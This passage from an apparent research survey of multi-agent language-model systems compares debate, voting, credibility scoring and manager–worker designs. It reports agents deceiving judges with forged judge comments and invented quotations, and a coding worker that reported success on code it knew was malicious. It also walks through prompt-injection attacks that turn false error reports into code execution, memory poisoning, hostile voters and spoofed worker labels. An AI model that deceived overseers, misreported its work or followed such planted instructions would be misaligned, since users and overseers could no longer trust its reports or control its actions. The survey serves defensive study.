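The judge raised accuracy in all six comparisons, and in all eight with three debaters. Accuracy is a fairer measure than collapse rates, which exaggerate the judge's benefit. Without a judge, a debate that ends with the debaters still disagreeing counts as a collapse, but this can't happen with a judge, who always gives one answer. With three debaters, five of the eight collapse rates were still higher with a judge, although accuracy was higher too.

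Part of the judge's benefit may also come from adding Qwen. Two Llama debaters with a Qwen judge scored no higher than Qwen answering alone without a debate, with 65.6% against 66.5% on MMLU-Pro and 85.3% against 85.5% on CommonsenseQA.

The evidence that sycophancy causes these collapses is weaker than it looks. GPT-5-mini scored each agent's sycophancy in the CommonsenseQA debates, and agents with high scores were much more likely to abandon correct answers (a correlation of 0.90). But GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning, so the two measures partly count the same behaviour.

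Yao and colleagues also tested this more directly by instructing the agents to be more or less agreeable. Accuracy was usually lowest when the debaters were highly agreeable, although the effect was modest. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations of instructions was 5.9 points, on MMLU-Pro. Making the judge more or less agreeable changed accuracy very little.

Sycophancy overlaps with conformity, which Carro and colleagues define as a judge's tendency to adopt the majority view of its panel. Two debaters can be sycophantic towards each other without conforming in this sense, because a pair has no majority. Conformity is easy to measure by counting the judges that change sides, but the count alone does not distinguish a judge that defers to the majority from one persuaded by a better argument. Carro and colleagues therefore also checked whether the changes moved judges towards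 the truth.

In one experiment, model judges received either true or false background beliefs, read a debate, and then deliberated in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

Judges who changed their answers did not reliably move to the correct side. In panels of seven copies of one judge, minority judges gave up their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, minority judges changed sides 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% of the time when they were wrong. Adding more copies of one judge therefore offers little protection against an error they share.

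### Debate as a test for harmful responses

Developers also use debate to decide whether another model's response is harmful. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) compared four ways of scoring a response for harm. In the first, a single agent scored the response. In the second, another agent reviewed the first agent's score and reasoning, and the system then combined their scores. In the third, debate, one agent argued that the response was risky, another argued that it was safe, and a judge scored it several times. In the fourth, majority voting, one model scored the response 10, 20 or 40 times without discussion.

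For each of five kinds of harm, Luo and Laban drew 200 risky and 200 safe responses, with their human labels, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen-Plus. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy for four kinds of harm. The number of model calls per response follows from the settings and is a rough guide to cost.

| Design | Model calls | Privacy violation | Mental manipulation | Insults | Psychological harm |
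|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1 | 81.5% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Second agent corrects | 2 | 87.0% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| Debate | 7 to 19 | 75.5% | 64.5% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Vote of 10 | 10 | 82.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 75.5% |

Debate was less accurate than a single scorer for all four kinds of harm and with all three models. The correcting agent was more accurate than a single scorer in all 12 combinations and cost far less than debate. The paper's abstract says that multi-agent designs in general outperform a single scorer, but this is not true of debate.

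Debate failed by flagging too many safe responses. On privacy violations, GPT-4o-mini alone missed 18% of the risky responses and wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones. In debate, it missed only 1% but wrongly flagged about 48%. This might be acceptable for a crisis service that sends every flagged message to a trained person, but it would be very bad for automatic blocking.

One likely cause is that one agent in Luo and Laban's design always argued that the response was risky, even when it was harmless. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, so its objections carried some information. The cut-off score for calling a response risky may also be too low for debate. Luo and Laban report how often each design scores a risky response higher than a safe one, which does not depend on the cut-off. By that measure, debate beat the single scorer in seven of the 12 combinations.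 A higher cut-off might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from debate. Its test set, HAJailBench, has 11,100 responses from 11 target-model configurations, collected by trying 12 attack methods on 100 harmful goals. One person scored each response from 1 to 10, and two more reviewed it if that score and those of two reference models differed by more than two points. The attacks targeted the models that wrote the responses, not the judge.

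In Lin and colleagues' system, a program first screens out clear refusals and chooses five safety questions that suit the case. A critic and a defender debate those questions, and a judge gives the final score. Cohen's kappa measures how well the scores agree with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
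| GPT-4o alone | 0.759 | $0.00090 |
| Qwen3-14B, full system without debate | 0.571 | $0.00012 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.696 | $0.00029 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.733 | $0.00041 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.722 | $0.00047 |

The first round gave about three quarters of the gain, much as a single objection was enough for Elasky and colleagues. Three rounds nearly matched GPT-4o at 46% of the cost, at July–August 2025 prices. The saving was small, since judging all 11,100 responses would cost about $4.60 with debate and $10 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also an old baseline, first released in 2024.

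The human labels may slightly favour GPT-4o, because it was one of the two models whose scores determined which responses got a second review. The reviewers never saw the model scores, but if GPT-4o and the first human made the same mistake, the response was less likely to get a second review and the mistake was more likely to stay in the labels.

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate why debate helped in one and hurt in the other. Lin and colleagues gave both debaters the same specific questions and screened out refusals first, which probably limited vague arguments about risk. It may also be easier to settle whether a response would help someone carry out a harmful goal than whether it might cause distress. Their small judge's kappa was only 0.571 before any debate, so it also had plenty of room to improve.

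### What an attacker can reach

An attacker gains most by misleading the judge, since no other agent reviews its ruling. Even if the designer keeps the outsider's document from the judge, the judge must still read the transcript, which either debater can write in. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. When the proposer was trained against a critic, the same judge did not encounter this trick late in training. The weakness is similar to the false authority that misled chains, because the judge receives arguments and supposed rulings in one stream of text.

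Early claims in the transcript may also carry too much weight. In *ChatEval*, several models debate the quality of a text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that ChatEval's judgments became less robust partly because agents organised the discussion around the first persuasive argument instead of assessing the text afresh. This explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with selected cases rather than a measurement of the effect.

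An attacker who controls a debater can succeed with a false argument if it persuades the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic learned to write long arguments, which the judge favoured, and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The critics did this without an attacker's involvement, because training rewarded them for winning even when their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions.

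Other agents are also vulnerable to persuasion. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that in one debate among three copies of a small Qwen model, wrong arguments swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of the cases that began in disagreement. Researchers have also found that debate can amplify harmful requests.

An ordinary program could catch invented quotations by searching for them in the original document, but the judge would still need some access to the evidence to catch an accurate quotation that misleads by leaving out the next sentence. Elasky and colleagues also recommend that, before deployment, developers measure whether the critic outperforms the judge on the intended task. Their results suggest that developers should also measure whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

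In the closest test these studies offer of a compromised debater, Kenton and colleagues instructed both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. With further training, the proposer ignored its instruction and solved the problems correctly, because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge still believed many of them. The proposer's recovery is little reassurance about deployed systems, where a compromised agent would not normally be retrained with rewards for correct work. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler case, a debater that makes planted errors, in their comparison of six systems.

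## Peer discussion and voting: when a majority helps

A vote replaces the judge with a count of the peers' answers, whether or not they discuss the question first. In the chairs example, five agents could each check the invoice against the records, so one agent's careless reading would not decide whether the company pays. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the agents misjudge the same invoices.

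### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose an odd number n of agents choose between two options. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2

Here k is the number of agents that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k agents from the n. If five agents are each right 80% of the time, exactly three are right in 20.5% of cases, four in 41.0% and all five in 32.8%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

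This gain mostly disappears if one of the five always votes wrongly, because at least three of the other four must then be right, and accuracy falls to 81.9%. If all five make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent using a fifth of the compute. Voting lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. Five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 32% of the time.

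With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group of independent agents will almost always pick the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other. Their guarantee applies only above K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. If each agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the guarantee requires more than 100 agents, whereas their main experiments use five.

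### How far errors coincide

One way to check for independence is to compare a measured vote with the formula's prediction. Choi and colleagues polled five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, polled five copies of GPT-4o. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, polled groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. None of the three studies planted errors. The predictions below are calculated from the single-agent scores and are minimums, because the formula doesn't count cases where the right answer wins with less than half the votes.

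| Study | Voters | Questions | One agent | Vote if errors were independent | Measured vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Five Qwen | Random arithmetic | 81.4% | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Five Qwen | Professional medicine | 78.7% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Hao and colleagues | Five GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | 75.1% | 89.8% | 76.2% |
| Wynn and colleagues | Three GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 82.6% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
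| Wynn and colleagues | One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | MMLU | 82.6% and 55.6% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Voting worked very well on arithmetic, probably because the wrong answers were split among many numbers, which left the correct answer with the most votes. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies mostly made the same mistakes, and voting added about one point or nothing. All five GPT-4o agents gave the same answer to 79% of the questions. Some of this agreement arose because Hao and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies at random, to zero.

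The last row indirectly measures how often different models make errors on the same questions. The vote scored 6.7 points below the prediction, and the same mixture fell 3.0 and 3.6 points short on the other two tests. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini and Llama often fail on the same questions, although each score has a standard error of about two points and some of the shortfall may come from errors that the two Llamas share. Using a second company's model therefore gives less protection than the formula implies.

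### Separating the vote from the discussion

When peers discuss a question and then vote, any gain over a single agent could come from the discussion or the vote. Choi and colleagues separated the two by also taking a vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion. They tested two small models on seven sets of questions, and the table gives the average accuracy across all seven.

| Method, with five agents | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
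|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, two rounds, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all, five rounds, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some of the others, two rounds, then vote | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote on first answers had the best average for both models. With discussion, half of the 18 combinations of model, design and number of rounds scored below one agent alone, so the paper's averages don't support its claim that discussion consistently outperforms a single agent.

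The averages obscure large differences between tasks. With Qwen, two rounds of discussion beat the plain vote on four of the seven sets and tied on a fifth. The vote's average lead comes from school mathematics problems and, above all, arithmetic, where it scored 99% and discussion 76%. Without the arithmetic set, both methods average about 73% for Qwen, though the vote still leads by 2.5 points for Llama. The results suggest that voting does at least as well as discussion on average and uses less compute, but they do not show that discussion is useless.

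Choi and colleagues also found that the way software extracts agents' answers can reverse the ranking of discussion and voting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction program. When they required every agent to use a fixed answer format, discussion scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some earlier reports that discussion beats voting may therefore reflect answers that the software failed to recognise.

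### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as something like an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds eight marbles for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer 80% of the time. In each round, the agent reads five answers, including its own, and adds one marble for each. If its peers are also right 80% of the time, four of the five new marbles will be for the right answer on average, so the expected share of right marbles is (8 + 4)/(10 + 5), which is still 80%.

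In symbols, let p be the agent's current chance of being right, A the number of marbles in its urn and m the number of answers it reads. Then

E[p_next] = (Ap + mp)/(A + m) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Here, that quantity is the agent's chance of being right. A particular discussion can raise it to 87% if all five answers are right, or lower it to 67% if only two are, but these changes cancel out on average.

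The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds if all the agents start out identical and read everyone. The paper gives counterexamples with agents arranged in a line or a ring, and its experiments include a ring. It also shows that the belief of a mixed group as a whole can be a martingale even when individual beliefs are not, if everyone reads everyone and all the urns are the same size.

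A more important assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If an agent notices that a peer has found the missing delivery note, that peer's answer should count for more than one marble, and accuracy can rise. The theorem therefore shows that discussion can't help on average if agents respond only to the number of peers behind each answer. Experiments are needed to test whether real agents also weigh the reasons.

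Even under this model, discussion slightly harms the vote. In the urn example, each agent's expected accuracy stays at 80%, but all five now share the same lucky or unlucky set of new marbles. Averaged over the possible sets, the vote is right 94.2% of the time before discussion and 93.2% after one round.

The paper's evidence that accuracy stays flat is mixed. On most question sets, the agents' average accuracy barely changed between rounds one and five, but on formal logic Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. If round one is the first round after agents read each other's answers, as the paper's notation implies, these figures also leave out the effect of the first exchange. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time, while the five agents averaged 54.0% in round one, a drop that a martingale would not produce.

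Choi and colleagues then tested two rule changes. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. In the two-round design where all agents read each other's responses, either change raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to about 76%. This is still slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%, so the changes may mainly preserve what the first vote had already found.

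### How peers change each other's answers

Wynn and colleagues compared the votes of ten groups of three agents before and after two rounds of discussion. They used 100 questions from each of three tests and repeated each experiment five times. Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

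Discussion sometimes helped mixed groups. When GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral discussed MMLU questions together, the accuracy of their vote rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so a user would have done much better to ask only that model.

Agents that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reliably reduce changes from right to wrong.

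These counts can't show how many agents would have changed their answers without peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included that comparison. Ten copies of a small model answered, revised twice and then voted under three conditions. Each agent read the other nine agents' responses in the first, reread only its own in the second, and received reasoning about unrelated problems in the third. The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school mathematics problems, and selected difficult MMLU subjects.

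| Test | Model | Vote after reading peers | Vote after revising alone | Vote after reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Difficult MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Difficult MMLU | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
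| Difficult MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Agents that read their peers' answers scored lower than agents that revised alone in every row, and used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the four Qwen and Ministral rows, they scored significantly lower than the better of the two alternatives. The Ministral result on GSM-Hard is probably exaggerated because those agents were limited to 350 tokens per answer. On the MMLU questions, the same limit left 82% of Ministral's answers unreadable until Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it.

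They also report that Qwen agents on the MMLU questions changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers. They call this a net benefit that was then lost in the vote. But about 60 of every 100 agents started with the right answer, so those 100 agents lost 7.7 right answers and gained 7.6, which left almost no net benefit to lose in the vote.

### Conformity and ordinary reconsideration

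Hao and colleagues separated the two most carefully. They had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and followed 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with their answers only, and with their answers and reasoning.

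Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing peers' answers came from agents that also changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. Counting every change as conformity would therefore greatly overstate conformity.

Under Hao and colleagues' strict measure, an agent conformed only if it kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer when shown it without reasons. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29%. Of these changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Conformity in this sense is not always harmful, since the number of peers who give an answer is some evidence that it is correct.

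Whether peers help or hurt an agent's accuracy depends heavily on their answers. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer therefore had little effect when the other three agreed on a wrong answer.

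Wynn and colleagues found more harmful changes than helpful ones, while Hao and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the difference may be that Hao and colleagues followed only disputed questions, on which 37% of first answers were right, so their agents had fewer right answers to abandon.

Reading other agents' full reasoning improved individual accuracy but not the accuracy of the vote. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read the reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote scored 77.35% in both conditions, because reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong. Reading the reasoning also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

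GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and its rates may not hold for other models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered them alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. All these studies also use questions with known answers, and peers that use tools to carry out longer tasks may behave differently.

### One hostile voter

A compromised agent can lower a group's accuracy by voting wrongly and by persuading other agents. If five agents vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that always votes wrongly lowers this to 81.9%. If the agents talk first and the compromised agent's arguments reduce each honest agent's accuracy to 70%, the majority would be right only 65% of the time. Two agents that always vote wrongly would reduce the group's accuracy to 51% without persuading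 anyone, and three would control every result.

*Multiagent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration of the persuasive effect by placing an adversary among debating models. According to *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), the adversary could change how the other agents behaved and degrade the whole system's performance, through its own answers or through deceptive messages. A group in which all agents read each other's output is especially exposed, because the adversary reaches every voter directly.

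Later work by Hao and colleagues measured how much a persuasive explanation adds to a peer's influence. They told each agent that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it one peer that gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87% of the time when the peer gave a plausible argument about the question. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates overstate the ordinary risk because they chose questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving way. The increase from adding an argument is more informative, and it appeared in all three models.

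Blocking bad influence without also blocking good influence is hard. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were likely to adopt a peer's answer and instructed them to think independently. This reduced both harmful and helpful answer changes, and accuracy did not measurably improve. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead train a controller to choose which peers each agent reads. The training reward depends on whether the group's final answer is correct, so the controller cannot learn which peers to choose without outside information about the truth.

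### Credibility scores and a hostile majority

Ebrahimi and colleagues claim that their system can tolerate a hostile majority. It gives every agent a credibility score, starting at a default such as 0.5, and updates the score after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + ηcr)

Here r is a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of the group's answer, c is the agent's contribution to that answer, and η controls how fast scores change. An agent that contributes heavily to bad answers loses credibility, and a coordinating model then gives that agent's answers less weight.

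The reward can't safely come from the group's own vote, since three hostile agents out of five would reward each other. In the experiments, GPT-4o mini, a stronger model outside the group, set the reward by scoring each final answer. In groups that talked, it also read the discussion to estimate each agent's contribution. The system therefore relies on an outside judge to tolerate a hostile majority, and it also assumes an honest coordinator.

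Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the small Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the accuracy of a group of Qwen agents on GSM8K fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini often misjudged answers to programming problems. A single Llama agent solved 32% of these problems before any discussion, while the group with credibility scores solved at most 16%. The researchers point out that a judge good enough to fix this might do better answering the question itself.

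With three hostile agents and two honest ones, the coordinator usually did better with credibility scores than without them, by 10.5 points for one Qwen group on GSM8K. But plain majority voting did even better on GSM8K. It could not have done so if the three hostile agents had always voted for the same wrong answer, but they sometimes switched to the right one, perhaps because the honest agents persuaded them. The experiments therefore tested a less consistently hostile majority than the claim suggests.

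On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed near 31% with one to four hostile agents. Guessing among four options would give 25%, though Ebrahimi and colleagues present the result as stability. An attacker could also answer honestly until its score was high and then lie about one large invoice. Its score would fall only after the payment, and only if the judge noticed the lie.

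### Why fault-tolerant voting does not solve shared errors

Engineers have long used voting to protect computers against faults. If one of three copies of a control computer breaks, the other two can outvote it. Byzantine agreement methods handle members that may lie or send different messages to different recipients. They typically need at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so withstanding one faulty member takes four members in total.

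These guarantees hold only when a limited number of members fail at once. A broken wire in one computer usually leaves the others working, but five agents on the same model may all overlook the same note about a deposit. All five have then failed, and no majority rule can select a correct answer that none of them gave. A line planted in the supplier's PDF may likewise mislead every copy of the model that reads it.

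Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest members settle on the same value, even if some others lie about what they received, but that value may be false. Five agents could all follow the method correctly and still agree to pay the wrong account.

Adding more copies would not help with either problem, but a check that fails for different reasons might. For example, an ordinary program could compare the bank account on the invoice with the one the company has on file.

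## Managers and workers: what a central coordinator catches and how it is hijacked

A manager can catch errors by comparing its workers' results. If one worker reads €6,200 on the invoice and another finds an order for €4,650, the manager can see that the figures differ and stop the payment. This catches honest mistakes as well as attacks, provided the manager has two independent results to compare.

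Status reports are harder to check. When a worker reports that it could not open a file or that it has finished a job, the manager usually has no second report to compare it with. In the system in *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), for example, the manager has instructions to verify workers' responses, but the database worker returns only an answer in ordinary language, and the email worker returns only a confirmation that it sent the message. The manager's instructions to follow up on unclear responses don't help when a report is clear but false.

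### How a false report becomes an order

Triedman and colleagues showed that an outsider can exploit this weakness to take control of a whole system. The user asks for a web page or file, and the manager sends a worker to read it. The attacker has written the content to look like a routine error report with a suggested fix. The worker passes this on as its own report. The manager's job includes working around errors, so it tells a second worker, which can run programs, to apply the fix, and that worker runs the attacker's code.

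Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, a term from a 1988 paper by Hardy. A deputy is a program with legitimate powers, and it is confused when someone without those powers gets it to use them on their behalf. In the chairs example, neither the supplier nor the worker that reads the invoice can make a payment. But if that worker relays a false report and the manager accepts it, the payment worker may send the money on the manager's orders. Each agent responds to another agent it has reason to trust, without recognizing that it is doing what the supplier wants.

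Triedman and colleagues tested three software frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. They compared three topologies: a manager that chose the next worker, a manager that also kept a written ledger of the task, and a "round robin" in which agents took turns in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. They counted an attack as successful if the system tried to run the attacker's code.

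| Framework and arrangement | Attack from a web page, published average | Average of the published results for each model | Ordinary indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, manager with ledger | 58% | 67% | 0% |
| AutoGen, manager without ledger | 64% | 70% | No result |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 77% | 1% |
| CrewAI, manager | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 49% | 0% |

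The published averages range from 45% to 64%, but the results for individual models give averages of 49% to 77%. Triedman and colleagues appear to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for local files, because each set matches the individual results for the other.

Either way, running the agents in a fixed order gave no protection. The agent that runs code always got a turn and could see part of the record of the other agents' work, so the false report could probably reach it even without a manager. In the invoice pipeline, by contrast, each agent received only the previous agent's output.

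The near-zero rates for ordinary injection come from three existing attack templates. Those templates failed on these systems, but that does not show that the systems resist injection in general.

The results for GPT-4o are the best evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe system. When a user directly asked systems using GPT-4o to run the same kind of malicious code, they refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the attack came from a web page, they ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework and arrangement. In several CrewAI runs, the coding worker identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the manager. The manager relied on that metadata rather than the warnings in the code, and told the worker to run it.

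A more capable manager didn't help against a longer attack that stole personal data. In CrewAI, attacks from a web page succeeded 18% to 27% of the time with GPT-4o as manager and 3% to 18% with GPT-4o-mini. Triedman and colleagues suggest that better managers complete an attacker's steps more reliably, just as they complete a user's steps more reliably.

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a set of demonstrations by the security firm Trail of Bits, reproduces the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit. In one demonstration, a web page plants a false user preference in a worker's memory. The harm occurs only when the user later asks about a different page and the worker acts on the stored preference. In another, a language model checks web content for attacks, but the attack arrives by a route it does not check.

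### Attacks on newer models

Triedman and colleagues tested models from 2024. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports results for newer models under a different attack, which led a multi-agent web system through more than one hostile website. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and 0% with Claude 4.6. Claude 4.6 warned about the suspicious instructions in 92% of runs. When the GPT systems resisted, they gave no warning, so the user would not have known about the attack.

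Hardening the system stopped nearly all the attacks on Claude 4.5 but left the GPT models vulnerable. The choice of model mattered a great deal here, probably more than any difference between arrangements in the older tests. Each model had 36 runs, so a result of no successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 31% for malicious messages between agents and 28% for attacks that spread through the manager in a six-agent system. Filters on incoming content miss messages between agents because those messages never cross the system's outer boundary.

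*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines attacks in which the attacker has tampered with one worker and also controls part of the user's request. Success rates differed between stars and chains, and which topology was more vulnerable depended on which small model the agents used.

### Managers compared with other arrangements

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of attack on groups of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They used ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models. In AutoGen, they compared a manager with a ledger, a fixed order, and a "swarm" in which each agent chose which agent went next. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the ten models.

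| Attack | Manager | Fixed order | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request falsely attributed to someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Instruction planted in outside content | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

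The manager's clearest advantage was against planted instructions. An attack counted as successful here if an agent used a tool the attacker had supplied, which is an easier goal than running code on the user's computer. That may partly explain why ordinary injection worked 27% of the time here and almost never for Triedman and colleagues.

With a manager, the five commercial models followed fewer planted instructions and completed more harmless tasks than they did in a fixed order. On average, they completed 58% of harmless tasks with a manager and 41% in a fixed order. They followed planted instructions 16% of the time with a manager, compared with 38% in a fixed order. The five open models also followed planted instructions less often with a manager, but they completed fewer harmless tasks, so some of the apparent safety may have come from being less able to carry out instructions of any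 kind.

However, the managers rarely recognised the attack. Across the ten models, the system refused only about 4% of the time when it met a planted instruction. In another 69% of cases, Kavathekar and colleagues classed the outcome as a failed attempt. Managers also gave no protection against harmful instructions in the user's own request, perhaps because a manager can split such a request into parts that look innocent to each worker.

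The result was closer in CrewAI, where the average safety score (higher is safer) was 37.1 with a manager and 36.0 with a fixed sequence. The small Llama 3.1 model distorts these averages because it refused so often. With each of the other six models, the manager scored higher, by 0.2 to 11.6 points. Kavathekar and colleagues also conclude that CrewAI is safer than AutoGen because it assigns tasks to agents before work starts. Without Llama, the two frameworks' managers score almost the same on the six models they share, 30.5 and 30.9, though CrewAI's fixed sequence still scores higher than AutoGen's.

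### Authority from a label

In the attacks above, the manager accepted a false report. A manager can also give power to the wrong worker when another worker's report is correct. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave each manager four workers, one of which had a hidden goal of ignoring dangers, carrying out an attack or seeking control. The manager couldn't change files itself, so only a worker it had authorised could do damage. The manager received a label for each worker, such as its model name, its capability tier or whether it belonged to the manager's own model family, and some of these labels were false.

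The experiment covered eight managers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and three programs for running agents, called OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. Across the 16 combinations of manager and program, managers followed the risky worker in an average of 72.0% of the cases where another worker had contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100%. These cases seem to be uncommon, since Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs out of 27,826 in which a risky worker kept its authority after being contradicted. The rates for some managers may therefore rest on few runs. A language model scored the runs, and its agreement with experts on this measure was good but imperfect (a kappa of 0.72).

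Labels had a large effect on which workers the manager consulted. It obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. Labels had a much smaller effect on the system's actions. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. These differences may not come entirely from the labels, because the models behind the labels also change in the paper's worked examples.

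Consulting all four workers, rather than fewer, cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% but reduced how often the risk spread through the system by only five percentage points. When one worker recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84% of the time but decided the outcome only 25% of the time.

The timing of a correction also mattered. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the manager reversed its decision before any worker had acted, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a worker had completed a dangerous action, the system repaired the harm only 3.9% of the time.

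### Tiered review in healthcare

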